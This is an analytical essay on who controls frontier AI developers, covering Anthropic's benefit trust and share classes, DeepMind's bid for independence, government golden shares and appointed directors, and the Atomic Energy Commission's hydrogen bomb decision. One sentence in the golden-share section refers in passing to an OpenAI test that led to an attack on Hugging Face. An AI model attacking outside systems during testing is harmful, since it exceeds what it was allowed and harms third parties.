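Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company created the trust two years later. It is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim rather than holding property for particular people, as most trusts do. Its aim is to keep Anthropic balancing profit against the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust owns a single Class T share in the company, which pays nothing and has no vote on ordinary shareholder business but lets its holder elect and remove most of the board.

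Anthropic chose the first five trustees. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, explains that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They own no shares, so they don't get richer when the share price rises, but the directors they elect may own shares. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, has 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offering price.

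The trust gained its power in stages that depended on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised. It could elect one director at first and was to have the right to elect a majority within four years. Anthropic told journalists in 2024 that the trust would have that right by the end of the year. The trust elected Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, in May 2024 and Hastings a year later. Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joined the board in February 2026. The trust's directors became a majority, with four of the seven seats, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April 2026.

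The trust's directors lost their majority a month later, when Kreps resigned. His seat was still vacant on 7 October, according to loops, so they held three of the six occupied seats. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie.

### The shares listed in 2026

Anthropic gave the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus in June, filed a public version on 26 October and amended it on 2 November (National Law Review, *Anthropic's S-1*). Its IPO raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

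| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and employees | One per share on general matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
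| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters |

With ordinary dual-class shares, founders lose control if their stake shrinks too far. The Class F share has no such limit, because its weight adjusts to stay at 50.1 per cent however many new shares Anthropic issues. The founders' own Class A shares add to this. Each founder has about 1.6 per cent of the total vote through personal holdings, according to Financial Express, so if all seven agreed they would have

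50.1 + (7 × 1.6) = 61.3 per cent.

No single founder controls the Class F share. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and any four of the seven can usually decide how the LLC votes. If there is no majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. Amodei therefore has much less personal power than Musk has at SpaceX, although his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is one of the other six founders.

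The new structure mainly took power from investors. Before the listing, holders of voting preferred shares elected one director and ordinary shareholders elected two. The founders can now decide all three of those seats, while the trust keeps its four.

### If the trust wanted the chief executive dismissed

The trustees could not dismiss Amodei themselves because, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the trust acts only through the directors it elects. All four of those directors would have to vote for the dismissal if the other three directors opposed it. If one of the four seats were empty, the vote could tie three to three and the motion would fail, even if Amodei's conflict of interest stopped him from using a casting vote.

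If one of the four directors refused, the trustees could replace that person and try again. They might be reluctant, because directors are supposed to use their own judgement and the replacement would look like someone hired to cast a single vote. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the filing in detail in his newsletter, thezvi, writes that one of the trust's four seats is "trickier" than the others. If the trust couldn't fill that seat freely, it could count on only three votes out of seven.

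The trust would win the vote with four willing directors, but it might not prevail in the dispute that followed. The founders could keep Amodei on the board. Several of them also do work that would be hard to hand over quickly. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer, Tom Brown runs computing and Christopher Olah leads research into how the models work internally. If they threatened to leave with many of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, the directors would face much the same choice as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

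Amazon and Google could offer such a group jobs and computers, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff. But each owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. They would lose a great deal if its staff left, so they might prefer to press both sides to settle. The trust would have one advantage over OpenAI's directors, because it could replace a director who changed sides. The trustees would still need a successor whom the staff would accept, and the share structure does not help them find one.

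### If the founders wanted to change the trust

The founders' 50.1 per cent applies to general shareholder business, and the Class T share has its own amendment rules. Loops found that the charter in force before the listing required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholder to turn that share into an ordinary one. But Anthropic said in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Loops inferred that this power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

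Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is plausible because Anthropic gives employees Class E shares, which carry votes only on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares those employees have pledged to charity. But the cover of the filing doesn't list those matters or give a threshold for changing the trust, so it doesn't establish whether he is right.

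How easily the founders could change the trust depends heavily on the voting threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that the Class F share counted at its full weight and no separate employee vote was needed. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the seven founders would need another 13.7 points from the 38.7 held by everyone else, or about 35 per cent of those votes. At 85 per cent, they would need about 61 per cent of those votes. A separate employee vote would give staff a veto, but it would be a weak check if they were loyal to the founders.

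If Mowshowitz is right, the founders would probably lose this dispute alone but win it with the staff's support. That is a serious weakness, because employees might side with the founders against the trustees, as most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against its board. Employees who have pledged shares to charity may care less about profit than other shareholders, but they could still believe the founders understand the mission better than the trustees.

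Someone should arguably be able to overrule the trust, because the trustees choose one another and no election would remove them if they became careless or fell under somebody's influence. Some earlier critics worried that large investors such as Amazon and Google might hold this power. The new structure largely removes that concern, because those investors' Class N shares have no general votes, but it gives insiders more influence.

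### If investors wanted a trust director removed

Investors would lose this dispute because Class A shareholders don't vote on the directors the trust elects, and buying more shares wouldn't change that. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, Anthropic warns them that they cannot change the outcome of a director election "regardless of how they vote". OpenAI's shareholders, by comparison, can remove a director the Foundation appointed if enough of them agree.

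Investors could ask the trustees to act, or they could sue the director themselves. Under Delaware's rules for listed public benefit corporations, a group holding about 24,000 shares, valued at the offering price, could sue over how the director balanced competing interests, though it would probably lose. A court can remove a director for serious disloyalty, but not because investors dislike a decision to delay a model.

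Creditors and suppliers might have more influence than shareholders. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all on computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. At the end of September, before the share sale, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. That would cover the first year's bills, but the total commitment is nearly seven times as large. If the directors stopped releasing models for long, the company would need new money or easier terms. The trustees have no stake in the share price, but the directors they choose must still keep the company solvent.

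### If all the co-founders had left

The founders' special vote would eventually end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The share would therefore last about a year and a half after the number of eligible founders fell below three. Libnanews adds that other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

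The trust would keep its majority on the board if the Class T share still existed. Class A shareholders would elect the other directors and decide general matters, and the employees' Class E shares would expire. Directors would serve staggered three-year terms in three groups, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. A hostile investor would then need several elections to win all the shareholder-elected seats, and would still hold only a minority of the board.

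The trust would therefore win a dispute over its control of the board. It would also be safer than before, because the founders and employees could no longer combine to overrule it. The same filing covers the possibility that the Class T share disappears too. Directors would then still have to follow Anthropic's public-benefit purpose, but nobody independent would choose them.

But the founders may stay for decades. Mowshowitz expects their special vote to last well past the time when Anthropic expects AI to be vastly more capable than people. If so, the trust would have its greatest power after the decisions Anthropic created it for.

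### Criticism and the designers' reasons

Shareholders can normally vote out directors who put the public first, so Anthropic has an independent trust choose most of its directors. John Morley, a law professor at Yale, and the lawyers David Berger and Amy Simmerman helped design the trust and explained it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment, and for that reason it phased in the trust's power and allowed large majorities of shareholders to correct mistakes.

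The company gives a similar reason for the founders' votes. In its filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, it calls the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Founders and trustees together can protect a costly safety decision from impatient investors. The founders have also pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, so they personally gain less from a higher share price, although each would keep several billion dollars. None of this helps if the founders themselves make the mistake, and only the trust could then outvote them on the board.

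The trust's record gives some reason to doubt that it would. It could have chosen a majority of the board at the end of 2024 but didn't have one until April 2026. It then left a seat vacant for at least four months. The trustees may have been looking for unusually good candidates, and a bad director could do more harm than an empty seat. But an oversight body that is slow to fill its seats in quiet times may lack a vote it needs in a crisis.

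Critics also object to the trustees' backgrounds. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Paul Christiano, the best-known AI safety researcher among the first five trustees, left in 2024 for a government post. Later appointments include Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, works in global health.

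Trustees don't have to evaluate models, so an economist or a judge could be good at choosing directors. This defence would be stronger if the directors had the expertise that the trustees lack. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but when the company filed its prospectus the members were Narasimhan and Liddell, who know about medicines and government. The chair of OpenAI's equivalent committee is a professor of machine learning. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety among the subjects in which trustees are meant to have expertise, but this is an aim and doesn't show that they have it.

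The filing partly addresses the concern about secrecy. It disclosed the share classes and explained how the founders would vote, which outsiders had not fully known. Loops had also asked for the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. A summary in a prospectus can't replace these documents, because a dispute would depend on their exact wording. Outsiders also have little power to enforce them. Anthropic said in 2023 that the company and certain groups of long-term shareholders could enforce the trust, but these are the parties the trust is supposed to restrain.

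Another weakness is how the board finds candidates. Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company and doesn't require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to KSL. The trustees don't have to accept anyone she favours, but if they are busy they may come to rely on the names they receive, as shareholders usually do.

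### DeepMind's attempt to win independence from Google

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to get a similar separation after Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported $650 million. Google agreed to create an ethics board for DeepMind's technology, but the board seems to have met only once. The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure like those used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI.

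DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff in spring 2021 that the talks were over, Parmy Olson reported that year in the Wall Street Journal article *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Google would keep control, and a council made up mostly of its senior executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

Google had little reason to agree to an independent board, which could have refused to let it use technology it had paid for. Google already owned all of DeepMind and was funding its research. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed that year. Since Google owned the shares, the founders' main bargaining power was that they and their researchers might leave.

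Anthropic's founders created their trust while they still controlled the company and investors were competing to buy shares. Anyone who disliked the terms could decline. The founders also improved their own position in 2026, when demand for the shares was strong enough that investors accepted the Class F share. Hassabis and his colleagues, by contrast, had asked DeepMind's owner to give up control and offered nothing in return. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and kept the combined laboratory inside the company, with Hassabis in charge.

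## What can a government do with a golden share or appointed directors?

Anthropic's trust elects most of the company's directors while owning almost none of it. Governments have used similar devices for decades, mainly golden shares, which give a government a veto or a right of appointment that is out of proportion to any money it has invested. Governments usually create a golden share when they privatise a company in a strategic industry, according to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025). Britain has one in the defence company BAE Systems, and France has one in Thales.

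A government that wants influence over a company can ask for three different rights.

| Right | What the government can do | What it still cannot do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over listed decisions | Stop anything on the list | Stop anything else, or choose what happens instead | US Steel |
| Appointment of directors | See the board's papers and vote on all its business | Win a vote, unless it appoints a majority | Comsat |
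| Ordinary shares | Receive a share of the profits and usually vote | Outvote the other owners, unless its stake is very large | Intel |

### Golden shares in Britain and Europe

The British government sold many state-owned companies in the 1980s and 1990s. It wanted the money, but in some industries it didn't want a foreign buyer to take control. The Independent's *BAA under threat if court rules against golden share* names British Energy and National Grid among the companies where it kept a veto over any change of control. Other European governments kept similar powers, and Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* notes that some went beyond those of a majority shareholder.

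Ministers could also give up these powers. The golden share in the carmaker Jaguar was supposed to stop anyone from buying more than 15 per cent of the company before the end of 1990. The government waived it in 1989, and Ford bought Jaguar.

The airport operator BAA, which the British government privatised in 1987, needed ministers' consent to sell an airport or wind itself up. Its articles also prevented anyone from holding more than 15 per cent of the votes. In May 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against these arrangements and similar Spanish ones (press release, *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules*, 2003). The court had reasoned a year earlier that a government veto restricts the free movement of capital, which EU law protects, because it can discourage people from buying shares.

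The Court has allowed some golden shares. In 2002 it upheld Belgium's in two gas companies. The companies didn't need permission in advance, ministers could object only within strict time limits and only to protect energy supplies, and a court could review their reasons. Spain's law had no such safeguards. Investors couldn't tell in what circumstances officials would refuse approval (Mondaq, 2003).

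The BAA ruling threatened golden shares in 24 other British companies, according to The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA*. BAA had said it might become vulnerable to a takeover "in theory", and a consortium led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought it in 2006.

In October 2007 the Court extended this reasoning to board seats. A 1960 German law limited every Volkswagen shareholder to 20 per cent of the votes and required more than 80 per cent for major decisions, so the state of Lower Saxony, with about 20 per cent, could block them. The law also let the federal government and Lower Saxony each appoint two members of the supervisory board for as long as they held any shares. The Court objected that these rights gave public authorities more influence than their investment would normally buy. Germany repealed the voting cap and the appointment rights but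 kept the 80 per cent rule, and the Court accepted this in 2013.

A European government could probably justify a golden share in an AGI developer for reasons of public security. It would still have to specify which decisions it could block and on what grounds, and let a court review its justification.

### What the US Steel share allows

Golden shares are rare in the United States. In January 2025 President Joe Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying US Steel, citing national security. Donald Trump allowed the purchase that June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, which included a golden share for the government. US Steel now needs consent to do any of the following:

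- reduce the investment that Nippon promised, about $11 billion by 2028;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home abroad, or transfer production or jobs out of the country;
- make a significant purchase of a competing US business;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before June 2027, or its other plants before June 2035, with exceptions such as temporary idling;
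- make major changes to where it gets its steel and raw materials, again with exceptions.

Friedman and colleagues add that the share pays no dividends, has no other votes and can't pass to anyone else. The government therefore has no financial reason to favour higher profits. Fortune (2025) reported that the companies didn't release the national security agreement, but the vetoes are also in US Steel's public charter.

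The charter makes any listed act taken without consent "null and void", according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. Trump's June order, published in the Federal Register, is harsher because it permits the takeover only while the companies comply with the agreement.

Trump or someone he designates holds the power to consent while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments hold it at other times. In S&P Global (2025), Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who once worked on the government's reviews of foreign investment, called the president's direct role unique but thought it might make little practical difference, since both departments answer to the president. Another clause in the charter protects US Steel's managers at least as much as national security. It forbids Trump to designate anyone connected with Ancora, an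 investment firm that had tried to replace the company's chief executive.

Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), issued in November, gave William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, the power to consent. It also appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the one board seat that the government fills. The companies had called this director independent, which can only mean independent of US Steel and Nippon. Shapiro keeps the seat only while he works for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. He owes the company the same duties as any other director, but the president can end his appointment at will.

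The national security agreement also requires a Government Security Committee of three independent directors, who oversee compliance and report to both the board and the US government. This gives officials information that neither the veto nor a single board seat would guarantee.

### The dispute over Granite City

In September 2025 US Steel announced that it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, though it promised to keep paying the roughly 800 workers. It reversed the decision about two weeks later. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Trump had used his new power. The White House then confirmed that it had blocked the plan by threatening to use the share, according to *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision* (AP, 2025).

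US Steel said at the time only that it had found a solution, and declined to discuss the White House's claim. In 2026 its chief executive, David Burritt, denied in CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company* that Trump had vetoed the decision. Both accounts could be literally true, because Trump would not have needed to issue a veto if US Steel backed down after the threat. Burritt also said the company had restarted a blast furnace at the plant because demand had risen, so it may have had commercial reasons to keep the plant open. But given the timing, the threat probably mattered.

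The veto also may not have covered the plan. The charter protects the plant from closure, idling or sale, and US Steel could argue that none of these applied to a plant with 800 paid workers. The steelworkers' union accused the company of trying to "wiggle out" of its commitments, while US Steel insisted it had complied. Nobody tested the question in court.

On the first anniversary of the takeover, a reporter asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whether the government had used the share. "A little bit," he answered, but then indicated that it had not needed to. In CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*, he describes officials "just chatting" with the company about alternatives to cuts, and says that Burritt can settle a matter with Trump in a 30-second conversation. Such informal talks are quick, but they leave outsiders with no record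 of what the government asked for or gave in return. The agreement has also complicated the steelworkers' union's negotiations with US Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026).

### Small stakes in Intel and Chinese companies

In August 2025 the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel, for almost 10 per cent of its shares. The government became Intel's largest shareholder but received no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It may buy another 5 per cent if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, as SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* explains. That option discourages Intel from selling the factories but doesn't forbid it. The government has less formal power over Intel's decisions than its single share gives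 it over US Steel's.

Chinese state investors have bought much smaller stakes that give them more control. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences for the group's Chinese apps, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. The social media company Weibo has told US investors about a similar arrangement at one of its subsidiaries, where the state investor can also veto some decisions about content and financing. A fund linked to China's internet regulator bought 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023.

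One director in three can't win a vote alone, but the government that appointed this one can withdraw the company's licences. ByteDance said the stake in its subsidiary did not affect its business outside China. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a director who hears about plans early can pass on the government's objections before the board votes.

### The president's directors at Comsat

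Comsat, the American company that managed Intelsat's satellites in its early years, is the closest precedent for a sole AGI developer with government directors. The 1962 Act, reproduced in JAXA's *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, set it up as a profit-making company outside the government. Congress gave it a national monopoly over international satellite communications but reserved the right to change the Act at any time.

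The president appointed three of Comsat's fifteen directors with the Senate's consent, according to the amended Communications Satellite Act (copy on JAXA's site). The other twelve seats were divided equally between telecommunications carriers and other shareholders, according to a White House (1975) announcement. The president's directors therefore needed five more votes for a majority, and the Act gave them no veto.

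Lyndon Johnson's first choices in 1964 were Frederic Donner, chairman of General Motors; George Meany, president of the trade union federation AFL-CIO; and Clark Kerr, president of the University of California. They brought different perspectives, but all three had demanding jobs elsewhere and none was a satellite specialist. Gerald Ford reappointed Donner in 1975.

Published accounts contain little about how these directors behaved or whether they ever changed a decision. In *Letter to the Incorporators of the Communications Satellite Corporation*, Kennedy (1962) told the company's temporary first directors that they were not government officers but would need to stay in close contact with government agencies. In an oral history on COMSAT History, Joseph Charyk, the company's first president, recalled that the carriers' directors had a conflict of interest and stayed out of discussions about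 how Comsat should enter the domestic market. The directors appointed by the U.S. president faced a different difficulty, because nobody had clearly told them whether to represent the government, the public or the company.

Government directors did not prevent fraud at the Union Pacific railway. From 1864 the president appointed five directors, who could inspect the line and report to the secretary of the interior. Railway insiders still awarded inflated building contracts to Crédit Mobilier, a company they owned. A newspaper exposed the scheme in 1872. James Brooks, a congressman and government director, had obtained Crédit Mobilier shares in his son-in-law's name, and the House of Representatives censured him.

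### Government stakes and the White House Accord

Public reports of talks between the US government and AI developers concern money more than control. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Sam Altman had raised the idea with him in 2025. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing a 5 per cent stake, which Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, valued at $42.6 billion. Other AI companies would contribute similar stakes to a public fund, perhaps under an act of Congress.

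The reports mention no veto or board seat. Even voting shares would not let the government appoint an OpenAI director, because only the OpenAI Foundation can do that. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership, but Trump later told TIME that the government might take stakes in both companies (CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). China's government already has board rights in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. Both companies develop advanced AI, but the government appears to have sought these rights mainly to control online content.

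A stake could also weaken the government's judgement as a regulator. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports that critics are concerned about this conflict of interest. If a public fund paid households a dividend from AI profits, delaying a profitable model would cost voters money. The US government has also influenced releases without owning a stake. Ziady reports that it placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, then later lifted them, and that it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

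On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed on internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, and outside auditors. Each company must also choose an independent board committee to oversee the controls, receive reports from the team and auditors, and make sure problems are fixed. The committee clause, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), doesn't define independence or give the committee power to stop a training run.

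The accord doesn't legally bind the companies or their directors. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord leaves open the possibility that its terms will later become law. It also creates no government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. At Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, the committee's members would owe their seats to Zuckerberg and Musk. The reports might still be useful, because directors who received a written warning could no longer claim ignorance.

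### Would a golden share restrain an AGI developer?

A golden share could restrain a founder who controls the board. Musk can elect most of SpaceX's directors, but a properly drafted charter would prevent him from using his votes to remove the government's veto. The public could also read the list of vetoes, while officials who use export controls or private requests can keep their demands vague.

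Making unauthorised acts void would be much less effective for AGI than for steel. Voiding a merger or a change of name removes its legal effect, but a training run produces a model whether or not the company had permission. The charter would need to provide for physical controls over the computers, or penalties heavy enough to deter managers from starting an unauthorised run.

A veto also normally depends on the company asking for consent, which a manager might never do if he describes a risky run as routine maintenance. A veto that applied only to public releases would not have covered the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. An appointed director could ask questions, but managers would still prepare most of the answers. A committee like US Steel's would help more if it had technical staff and could inspect the systems without notice.

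Even a well-informed government may use its vetoes to block a safety pause. The US government's vetoes over US Steel are meant to keep plants open and maintain investment. If an AGI developer's charter copied them, a president could stop its board from idling a data centre or cutting spending after a safety failure. The concern is realistic because Trump rejected calls in September 2026 to slow AI development. It would be safer to limit the vetoes to steps such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, and to leave the board free to pause without anyone's consent.

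A president could still use a narrow veto to bargain, for example by approving a release only if the company gave the government private access to the model. The company might then defer to the president much as a captured board defers to its chief executive. Requiring the government to give written reasons, meet a short deadline and submit to court review, as in the Belgian case, would make such bargains harder to hide. Requiring two departments to consent would add little protection if the president could dismiss the heads of both.

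## How well did the US Atomic Energy Commission govern a state monopoly?

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made atomic energy almost entirely a US government monopoly. It put five civilians, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs) and nearly all the plants that made it. The commission ran the country's nuclear programme from 1947 until 1975. It kept a dangerous technology under civilian management and produced what the government wanted from it. But the president overruled its majority on the hydrogen bomb, and the commission judged the hazards of its own work poorly.

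### Who could overrule whom

The president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent and had to tell the Senate each nominee's qualifications. Commissioners could hold no other job. After a transitional period, they were to serve staggered five-year terms. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

| Body | What it could do | Who could overrule it |
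|---|---|---|
| Five commissioners | Own the material and plants, direct research, license private users | The president on bomb production; Congress by statute or budget |
| General manager | Run daily operations | The commissioners, though only the president could appoint one |
| General Advisory Committee, nine civilians | Give scientific and technical advice | The commissioners, who could ignore it |
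| Military Liaison Committee, army and navy officers | Object to the commission's military decisions | The secretaries of war and the navy, who decided whether to take an objection to the president |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 18 members of Congress | Demand information, summon witnesses, handle all atomic energy bills | Congress as a whole |

At first, the commissioners could only recommend whom to appoint or remove as general manager, so they lacked the main power that company directors have over a chief executive. Congress had given them that power by 1954.

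The president also decided each year how much fissile material the commission would produce. The commission could make bombs only with his express consent, renewed at least once a year, and he could order it to hand them to the armed forces. The Act also ranked public welfare, private enterprise and world peace below "the common defense and security", so a commissioner who opposed a weapon had to argue that it would not make the country safer.

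The military could appeal to the president through a cabinet secretary if it thought the commission was doing too little, but the scientific advisers had no such right if they thought it was doing too much.

### Congress and a missing bottle

In February 1949 staff at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago found that a bottle containing 289 grams of uranium had disappeared. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, reports that the commission took 79 days to tell the chairman of the Joint Committee, Senator Brien McMahon. By the time the story reached the newspapers, staff had recovered all but about four grams. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, of "incredible mismanagement", and the committee held hearings from May to August.

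The committee's majority cleared the commission, though Hickenlooper dissented. But Hewlett and Duncan conclude that the inquiry left Lilienthal exhausted and his colleagues cautious. Congress also barred the commission from starting construction without accurate estimates of the total cost. Officials expected this rule to delay one plant by at least five months.

The Joint Committee found the lost uranium easier to investigate than the weapons programme, because it did not know how many bombs the country had. The commission knew the number, but the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, would not let it help decide how many bombs the military needed. He regarded the commission as a producer and the armed forces as its customer. As a result, none of the bodies supervising the programme had both the facts and the authority to ask whether it was too large.

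### The advice of October 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, several years before many American officials had expected. Commissioner Lewis Strauss, a former investment banker, wanted the US to regain its lead with a "quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. An ordinary atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to ignite a second reaction that fused light atoms, with no natural limit to the size of the explosion.

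Strauss urged his colleagues to consult the General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden and had sent a letter in which he leaned reluctantly towards the Super.

None of the eight members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) would endorse a high-priority programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing one within five years, but that nobody could be sure without building and exploding it. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the US to promise unconditionally not to develop the bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same promise. All eight thought the bomb's main use would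 be to kill civilians on an enormous scale.

They also doubted that it would add much military strength. They expected a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs to devastate only 20 to 100 times the area. The figures fit a standard rule, by which the radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of the energy. The area then grows with the energy to the power of two-thirds:

100^(2/3) ≈ 22 and 1,000^(2/3) = 100.

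Between 20 and 100 ordinary bombs could devastate as large an area as one Super, and the committee could not say which would be cheaper. Its members did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they recommended studying ways to produce more fissile material and putting more effort into bombs for battlefield use.

### A majority that lost without a vote

Strauss didn't wait for this advice. On 5 October, the day he sent his proposal to Lilienthal, he had lunch with Admiral Sidney Souers, a friend from the navy who ran the staff of Truman's National Security Council. Souers found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the Super. Truman told him Strauss should bring the question to the White House quickly. Several physicists were campaigning too. Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez flew in from California and won over McMahon at lunch.

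Strauss was at first outvoted four to one on the hydrogen bomb, according to Time's *A Matter of Energy*, until Gordon Dean, McMahon's former law partner, joined him. Lilienthal's November 1949 memorandum to Truman, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, records the final division. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised against developing the bomb at that time. Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about arms control and, if that failed, to build the bomb with the military's agreement.

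If the commission had held a binding vote, the majority would have won three to two. According to the memorandum, the commission ordinarily took full responsibility for deciding whether to develop new weapons, after consulting the military. The commissioners referred this decision to Truman because its consequences were so large. They also expected McMahon's committee to act soon, so keeping the decision to themselves might have gained them only a few weeks.

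The Act let the president stop the commission from making bombs, but was less clear about whether he could order research that the commissioners opposed. The majority never tested this point, and it would have been a weak defence because Congress could have changed the law and the president could have replaced the commissioners as their terms expired.

Strauss (1949) made his own case two weeks later in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*. He argued that if the US gave up the weapon and the Soviet Union didn't, only the Soviet Union would have it. He pointed out that a scientific panel including some of the same advisers had recommended research on it in 1945. He also thought his colleagues had gone beyond their competence, because the commission could judge whether the bomb would work and what it would cost, but the Defense Department should judge its military value and the State Department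 its effect on allies.

The majority had deliberately rejected such a narrow role. Hastings-Woodhouse would give an AGI board a similar one, letting it decide whether a model was safe but not how the government used it. That rule would have excluded much of the majority's argument, because they were more worried about an arms race than about an accident.

Even the safety evidence changed quickly. According to the November memorandum, perhaps ten of the bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere. Sixteen days later, Strauss cited new studies that put the number at many hundreds.

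The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told Defence Secretary Johnson that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb. Senator McMahon sent Truman a long letter in favour of building it. Truman gave the question to a special committee of the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, Lilienthal, the membership that the National Security Council's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* describes. Three of the five commissioners had opposed the bomb, but the commission had only one of the committee's three seats. Lilienthal signed the committee's recommendation to go ahead, though he told Truman about his misgivings at a meeting that lasted about seven minutes.

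Truman announced his decision that day, 31 January 1950. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he said he had directed the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons". In a letter to Lilienthal, from the *Papers of Harry S Truman* (1950), he also told the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible and to settle the scale and pace of the work jointly with the Defense Department. Lilienthal left office two weeks later, and Truman made Dean chairman that summer.

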